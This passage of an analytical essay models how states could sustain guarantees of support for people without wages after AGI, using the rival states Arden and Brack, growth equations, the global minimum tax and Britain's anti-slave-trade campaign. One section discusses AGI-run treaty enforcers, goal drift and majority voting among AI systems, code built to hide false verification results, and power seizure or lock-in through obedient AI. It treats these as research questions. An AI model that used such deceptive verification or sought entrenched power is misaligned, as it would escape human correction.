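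The United States was much harder to bring into the agreement. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and the House of Representatives then passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries using the backstop against American companies. In June the G7 governments agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the main top-up rule and the backstop, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD accepted this arrangement in January 2026, with a review due by 2029.

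American companies still owe the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they operate. The United States also has its own minimum tax on their foreign profits, at roughly 12.6% to 14%, but it averages across high-tax and low-tax countries. Other members will top up the tax that a haven forgoes on a French company but not on an American one, so the haven can now offer more to the American company. The minimum tax still exists in 2026, but the United States, the largest country outside it, was strong enough to make the members change the rules.

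Another weakness for Arden is that companies may exclude some profit from the tax. The exclusion will settle at 5% of their payroll plus 5% of the value of their buildings and equipment in a country. If Brack hosts a data centre worth €1 billion that earns €80 million a year, the first €50 million can escape the top-up. The allowance makes sense for governments that mainly want to stop companies from moving profits on paper, but Arden worries that companies will move the machines themselves.

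Without that allowance, a 15% tax could fund Arden's charter. Arden needs €1 trillion a year, which the tax would raise from taxable profits of about €6.7 trillion, a third of the country's output. Profits might easily exceed that once wages have disappeared. But the agreement doesn't restrict how governments spend the revenue, so Brack could charge the full 15% and buy missiles with it.

### What made compliance pay

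Neither agreement relied much on trust. A customs laboratory could test a box of matches, and tax offices could work from accounts that large companies had to keep anyway. Upkeep should be easier to check than either, because 100 million people know whether their money has arrived. The danger is that it would erode slowly. Brack might keep paying the promised sum while prices rose, as Germany did with its asylum benefits, or it might stop people from complaining. An agreement would need measures that are hard to fake, such as independent counts of child deaths, and inspectors people could talk to in private.

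Arden would find it harder to copy the border measures. A white phosphorus match is chemically different from a safe one, but a computer chip from Brack may be identical to one from Arden, so members would have to judge products by their country of origin. They could remove Brack's advantage in their markets by charging its exports a tariff equal to what it saved by neglecting its people. The tariff would not stop Brack's factories from selling to one another or make its missiles more expensive.

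Both agreements could also start with only some of the countries they would eventually need. Seven countries were enough for the match convention, and the minimum tax works fairly well without a haven's consent if the countries where big companies have their headquarters take part. Arden may not be able to start with a partial agreement. If Brack is its only serious rival, a treaty among all the other countries would cover much of the world's trade but would leave out the state that Arden fears.

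When an agreement has few members, it is easier to tell who cheated and to respond. If there are only two, each knows whom to punish. But a large outsider can also threaten the members, as the United States did over the global minimum corporate tax.

### Treaties that machines enforce

Rival states have trouble binding their future selves, just as Arden's rulers would if they promised to pay later. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed land in that proportion and avoid the fighting. But 60% of the land would make the first country stronger, and it might then try to take more.

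He discusses robots, sometimes called "treaty bots", that two rivals would build together to enforce an agreement against either of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) go much further in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could set up an institution run by AGI, give it the power to defend itself, and expect it to pursue their chosen goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They mention a permanent ban on certain weapons as one possible goal, and a guarantee of food and shelter could be another.

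They argue that the institution would store its goals in many places, with error correction, so that no accident could erase or garble them. Machines would do all its work, so it would have no officials with ambitions of their own. If the machines' goals began to shift as they learned, the institution could restore an old copy, explain the new situation to it and ask what to do. It could also have several systems vote on hard decisions. If each of nine systems has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 0.09%.

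That figure assumes that the nine err independently. If all nine share a flaw from their training, they could vote unanimously for the same mistake. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid, but they accept that nobody yet knows how to make AGI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, without predicting that anyone will build it, and they don't expect it to be possible as soon as AGI arrives.

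The enforcer would also need to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength. Brack would have to let it into every data centre. If nobody could overturn the enforcer, it would in practice be a dominant power, no matter how many states had signed the agreement creating it.

Rivals would first have to trust the machine they had built together. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on a hypothetical case of two countries checking each other's nuclear disarmament. Software would compare each object with a known sample and report only whether they matched, to protect secrets. Contestants had to write code that looked sound to expert readers but gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for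 dismantling weapons it still had. Experts can read ordinary code like this line by line. The inner workings of today's AI systems are much harder to read, and Assadi doubts that future systems built in the same way would be transparent even to themselves.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests the less ambitious step of building superintelligent AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Arden would feel safer if Brack's machines worked like that, but it would still have to find out whether they did and whether Brack had other machines that didn't.

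Even with perfect enforcement, the parties would still have to decide what the machine should enforce. If Arden and Brack fixed upkeep at €10,000 a head and land then became very expensive, the machine might follow the agreement exactly and pay people too little to live on. An agreement that lasts for a million years should have some way of being corrected, but a government that wants to escape the agreement could try to exploit any such process. Enforcement also can't give the parties a reason to sign. Brack's rulers would have to agree to build the machine while they could still refuse, and they would do so only if they wanted what it was going to enforce.

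### What indifferent rulers would want in return

The payoffs so far describe what Carlsmith would call a wasteful race. They change if Brack's rulers do not care about their people. Suppose Brack still gets 3 when both pay and 5 when it alone stops, but now gets 4 when neither pays. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2

No government consistently gives next year twice the weight of this year, so repetition alone cannot sustain this bargain. Arden has to make paying more attractive to Brack or make a breakdown worse for it. If sanctions lower Brack's breakdown payoff to 2, the bargain holds when δ is at least 0.67. If Arden instead offers a yearly reward worth 1.5 for as long as Brack pays, the bargain holds when δ is at least 0.5.

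Governments have made concessions in exchange for labour standards before. France and Italy fought a trade war from 1886 until the early 1890s, which hurt Italian winemakers badly. Zandvliet reports that under a deal they reached in 1904, Italy promised to enforce a set of labour standards for its own workers, and in return France lowered tariffs on Italian goods and agreed not to discriminate against Italian workers in France.

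Arden could hardly afford to pay in cash. If it covered Brack's €1 trillion as well as its own, upkeep would take two-fifths of its surplus, and it would settle at 60% of Brack's size instead of 80%. Savings on arms are a more promising source of money. Suppose each state spends €3 trillion a year on its forces, and both could safely cut that by half. Arden could agree to the cut on the condition that Brack adopts a charter, and Brack would still come out €0.5 trillion a year ahead. But Brack's rulers might guess that Arden would accept the cut without the charter, since refusing it would cost Arden €1.5 trillion a year. They would then hold out for the cut alone, as Fearon would expect.

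To work, sanctions would have to cost Brack more than the €1 trillion it saves. If trade with Arden and its allies adds €3 trillion a year to Brack's income, losing a little over a third of that would be enough. After AGI, trade could add much less, because a country whose machines can make nearly everything needs fewer foreign goods. The allies would keep most of their leverage only where they supply goods or raw materials that Brack could not produce at home.

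A deposit might be more reliable. Assadi discusses a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and his co-authors that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay a large deposit in advance and lose it if they break their promises. In the growth equations, if capital grows at 10%, a fixed bill of €1 trillion a year has the same effect as giving up €10 trillion at the start. Brack would therefore have to deposit more than €10 trillion, half a year's output, for the deposit alone to make cheating unprofitable. The deposit could earn Brack a return while it was held, so it need not cost much. The hard part would be finding a holder from whom neither state could seize the money.

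To keep its own charter, Arden only needs Brack not to put what it saves by supporting no one into factories and weapons. A treaty could cap Brack's forces and investment and let its rulers spend the rest on palaces, which they might accept far more readily than a charter. Arden's dependents would then be about as safe as under a treaty that protected everybody, but Brack's 100 million people would still have nothing.

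## Protection by a dominant or secure power

A state far enough ahead of its rivals can commit to protecting people without their agreement, because it can bear the resulting disadvantage and still stay ahead. Britain was in something like this position in the nineteenth century. From 1807 to 1867 it worked to suppress the Atlantic slave trade while its competitors continued to profit from it.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

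Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the captives who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that Britain lost an average of 1.78% of its national income a year for sixty years as a result, along with about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease.

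| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

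These items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the figure for supplies to slave traders. With either total, policing the seas was the smallest item, and lost business made up about three-quarters of the cost.

Much of that business went to rivals. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by almost a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world production dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. This dilution was limited to one industry. West Indian sugar had been worth about 4% of Britain's national income, and the rest of the economy was industrialising faster than any other country's.

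In 1817 a British court ruled that Britain had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime, so the navy needed a treaty with each country before it could stop that country's slave ships. The British government paid Spain £400,000 for one that year. Slave traders responded by sailing under the flags of countries that had not agreed to searches. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic.

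Britain later used force to suppress the slave trade, but only against weak states. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil then began to enforce its ban on the trade. But Britain backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and 1858, and in 1845 French anger forced it to suspend a search agreement with France.

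Even in Brazil, warships were only part of the reason the slave trade ended. Brazil had outlawed the trade in 1831 but ignored the law, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that force worked in 1850 partly because the Brazilian state had become better able to enforce a ban. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, gives much of the credit to treaties that international and national courts enforced. Kaufmann and Pape, however, attribute about 80% of the trade's elimination to direct British efforts.

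Naval supremacy helps explain how Britain was able to persist in opposing the slave trade. After its victory at Trafalgar in 1805, it could lose sugar markets without much fear of invasion. But supremacy does not explain why Britain wanted to persist, since it also had the strongest navy when it was the largest slave trader.

Kaufmann and Pape trace the motive to domestic politics. The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, many of whom believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. After 1832 they made up about 21% of voters. The gap between the two main parties was only 4% to 16% of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither party could safely offend the Dissenters. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by the historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology was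 the main influence on how members of Parliament voted when opponents tried to end the patrols. At their peak, the patrols used more than 14% of the fleet.

Acting alone may even have helped. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that partners in a joint effort ask whether they are contributing more than their share, whereas a country acting alone can make persistence a matter of national pride.

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is an imperfect guide to the cost of supporting dependents. Planters wanted enslaved Africans for their labour, while nobody needs the labour of Arden's dependents. Britain gave up the profits of exploiting people but never undertook to support them. Its £20 million in compensation went to slave owners, and the people it freed had to work for a living. The campaign could also stop once Cuba banned slave imports in 1867, whereas Arden will have people to feed every year.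 Britain's example does show that a leading power can spend two generations bearing a cost that its rivals avoid, though this cost was only about a third of Arden's 5%.

### How much of a lead is enough

A lead of L years at a growth rate of g makes a state e^(gL) times as large as a rival on the same path. In the growth equations, fixed upkeep left Arden at 80% of the size of an equal rival. To end up level, Arden needs

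0.8 × e^(gL) = 1

which gives L = ln(1.25)/g, or about 2.2 years at 10% growth. In those 2.2 years Arden grows from 100 to 120 while paying upkeep of 2 a year. Brack then starts from 100. Arden's extra 20 is exactly the fund that would pay for its dependents for ever.

Offsetting a handicap of the same size would take a lead of 7.4 years at 3% growth, but only nine months at 30%. A lead of a few months therefore offsets little in today's economy but could offset a great deal after AGI.

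Catching up with a rival is much easier than becoming dominant. Suppose Arden wants a 90% chance of winning a war. If size matters a lot (m = 5 in the contest function), Arden has to be 1.55 times as large as Brack, which takes a lead of 6.6 years at 10% growth. If size matters less (m = 1), Arden has to be nine times as large, which takes about 24 years.

When upkeep is proportional, a head start only delays the point at which Brack catches up with Arden. If upkeep takes one percentage point off Arden's annual growth, a 25% head start lasts 22 years.

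### Outgrowing the rest of the world

These figures assume steady growth. Tom Davidson, who also wrote the critique of gradual disempowerment, considers what happens if growth keeps accelerating in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). After AGI, a country could turn output into more machine workers, which would produce more output and so still more workers. His illustration uses the equation

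Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to output, so a country that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate, and the larger of two countries pulls further and further ahead. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

Accelerating growth would make even fixed upkeep dangerous. Suppose Arden and Brack both start at 100 and initially grow at 10% a year, their growth rates rise in proportion to their size, and Arden subtracts upkeep of 2 from each year's growth. Arden is 57% of Brack's size after nine years and 12% after 9.9 years. At ten years, Brack's output becomes infinite in this equation. No real economy could reach that, but a long enough period of acceleration would have a similar effect. However, a head start of about nine months would cancel Arden's handicap.

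One objection Davidson considers is that a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, because countries that trade with one another grow as a unit and the others could otherwise form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to around 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

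No country can make everything it needs. Making advanced chips takes specialised firms in many countries, so cutting off trade would at first shrink every country's output. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a brief loss in return for lasting dominance, or gradually separate its economy from the others.

He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could take apart its robots and learn from its published results. American AI companies would also want to use German factories and workers, so many of the new robots would be built in Germany. To prevent copying, the American government would have to ban sales that its own companies wanted to make.

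In a LessWrong discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one critic replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times faster than people could, the leader would replace each machine while human engineers were still studying it. Davidson answered that the other countries would have AI to help them too. They disagree mainly about whether a country six months behind would have good enough AI to keep up, and nobody can settle that yet.

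Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their limits on chip exports and leave authoritarian countries behind. An alliance of states with charters could do the same, though this would make people in the excluded countries poorer. He also considers a small group that seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to block exports. Such a group would be well placed to outgrow the world, but it would be unlikely to protect anyone's dependents.

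A country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent. Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses Earth, so a country that claimed most of it while ahead could keep its advantage after others caught up technologically. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of space resources.

### Security without dominance

A protector does not have to be the largest power if nobody can conquer it. Davidson's essay leaves out war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that nuclear weapons have broken the link between economic size and domination. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States cannot impose its will on either. Davidson replied that a country with an enormous technological lead might eventually be able to destroy its rivals'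 weapons before they could retaliate.

Other technology could also give defenders an advantage. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill observes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks the advantage might last indefinitely between star systems, where even a weak owner could perhaps keep the systems it had.

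Suppose Arden and Brack spend the same share of output on arms, and each of Arden's units is worth ten of Brack's when defending its own territory. Arden then has at least an even chance of defending itself until it shrinks to a tenth of Brack's size. If proportional upkeep lowers Arden's growth rate by one percentage point, it takes 230 years to shrink that far. With fixed upkeep and steady growth, it never does. But under accelerating growth, Arden had already fallen to 12% of Brack's size after 9.9 years, so even a tenfold defensive advantage would not protect it for long.

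Secure borders also don't stop Brack from claiming resources outside them. If star systems belong to whoever arrives first and are easy to defend afterwards, the distribution of power at the start of settlement could last indefinitely. Arden might feed its dependents for millions of years and still control only a tiny part of the resources people could have had.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, asked whether natural selection would continue among several long-lived institutions with different values. Strong defences would stop selection through conquest, but governments could still copy a richer neighbour that had no charter. Strong defences also protect bad governments. North Korea's weapons protect its rulers from the United States, and similar weapons would protect Brack's rulers from anyone who wanted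 to help their people.

### Dropping a charter without a rival

A dominant Arden would not need to fear Brack, but its parliament could still repeal the guarantee. Britain partly gave in to a similar temptation while it was the leading power. It had taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, where slavery had been abolished. Kaufmann and Pape report that this cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. In 1841 a government fell after abolitionists opposed its proposal to equalise the duties.

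Five years later Parliament equalised the sugar duties anyway, because British consumers wanted cheaper sugar. No foreign power had forced the change. Brazil and Cuba expanded their plantations, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s. Yet Britain continued the naval part of its campaign against the trade, and in 1850 Parliament refused to withdraw the squadron from Africa.

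MacAskill expects that a single dominant power could last much longer than past empires. Conquest and competition have often forced governments to change, and a world government would face neither. He also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to develop the means of staying in power for another twenty, and then for another forty.

The process works only if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk halves in each later period, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10%, they have only a 35% chance of keeping power for ten periods. A government devoted to its charter could use the same process to make the charter last, for example by having AI systems enforce it.

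But the government's members may not stay united. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent such splits. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the government would be strong enough, because its power to resist a rich elite comes from the population. If most people were relatively poor, the elite could decide to stop sharing a country with them.

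Arden's dependents would be the easiest people to exclude, since a bloc would lose no output without them. A faction could also buy support with the €1 trillion spent on their upkeep each year, which would give a million supporters €1 million each. The dependents would have far more votes, but they would lose only €10,000 each and might find it harder to organise.

### When the dominant power has no charter

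Anything that could make Arden's protection last could also make Brack's indifference last. MacAskill thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. He also expects that rulers will eventually be able to choose future generations' preferences. A dictator could then leave a charter formally in force while creating people who were content with very little.

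A contest for dominance also puts both populations at risk. If Arden and Brack coexist and Arden keeps its charter, 100 million of their 200 million people are protected. Suppose instead that they fight until one rules both countries, and that Arden would extend its charter to everyone if it won. At 80% of Brack's size and with m = 5, Arden has a 25% chance of winning. There is then a 75% chance that nobody would be protected, and the average number of people protected falls from 100 million to 50 million.

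The economist Robin Hanson raises a more general worry, that a central authority strong enough to restrain competition could itself freeze society's values, probably much sooner than competition would. He makes this objection in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, which proposed limiting competition between values to give humanity time to work out which were best. Hanson thinks many people favour such an authority because they are confident their own values are right and fear those values would lose.

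Hanson also doubts that long-lived institutions keep their values. Firms, cities and nations can survive for centuries while their values change, and software needs repair even though it does not age. A dominant Arden might gradually stop caring about its dependents if he is right, and they would have no other country to turn to. If he is wrong, a dominant Brack might never start caring about its own. Competition makes a charter harder to maintain, but if one state abandons its charter, another may still have one.

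Arden could avoid much of this danger by aiming only to keep up with Brack and defend itself. It would need a lead of about two years instead of seven or more, and it would not need the power to govern anyone else. But Brack's people would remain unprotected. Britain could have made the same choice by enforcing the ban on its own ships and leaving the rest of the trade alone.
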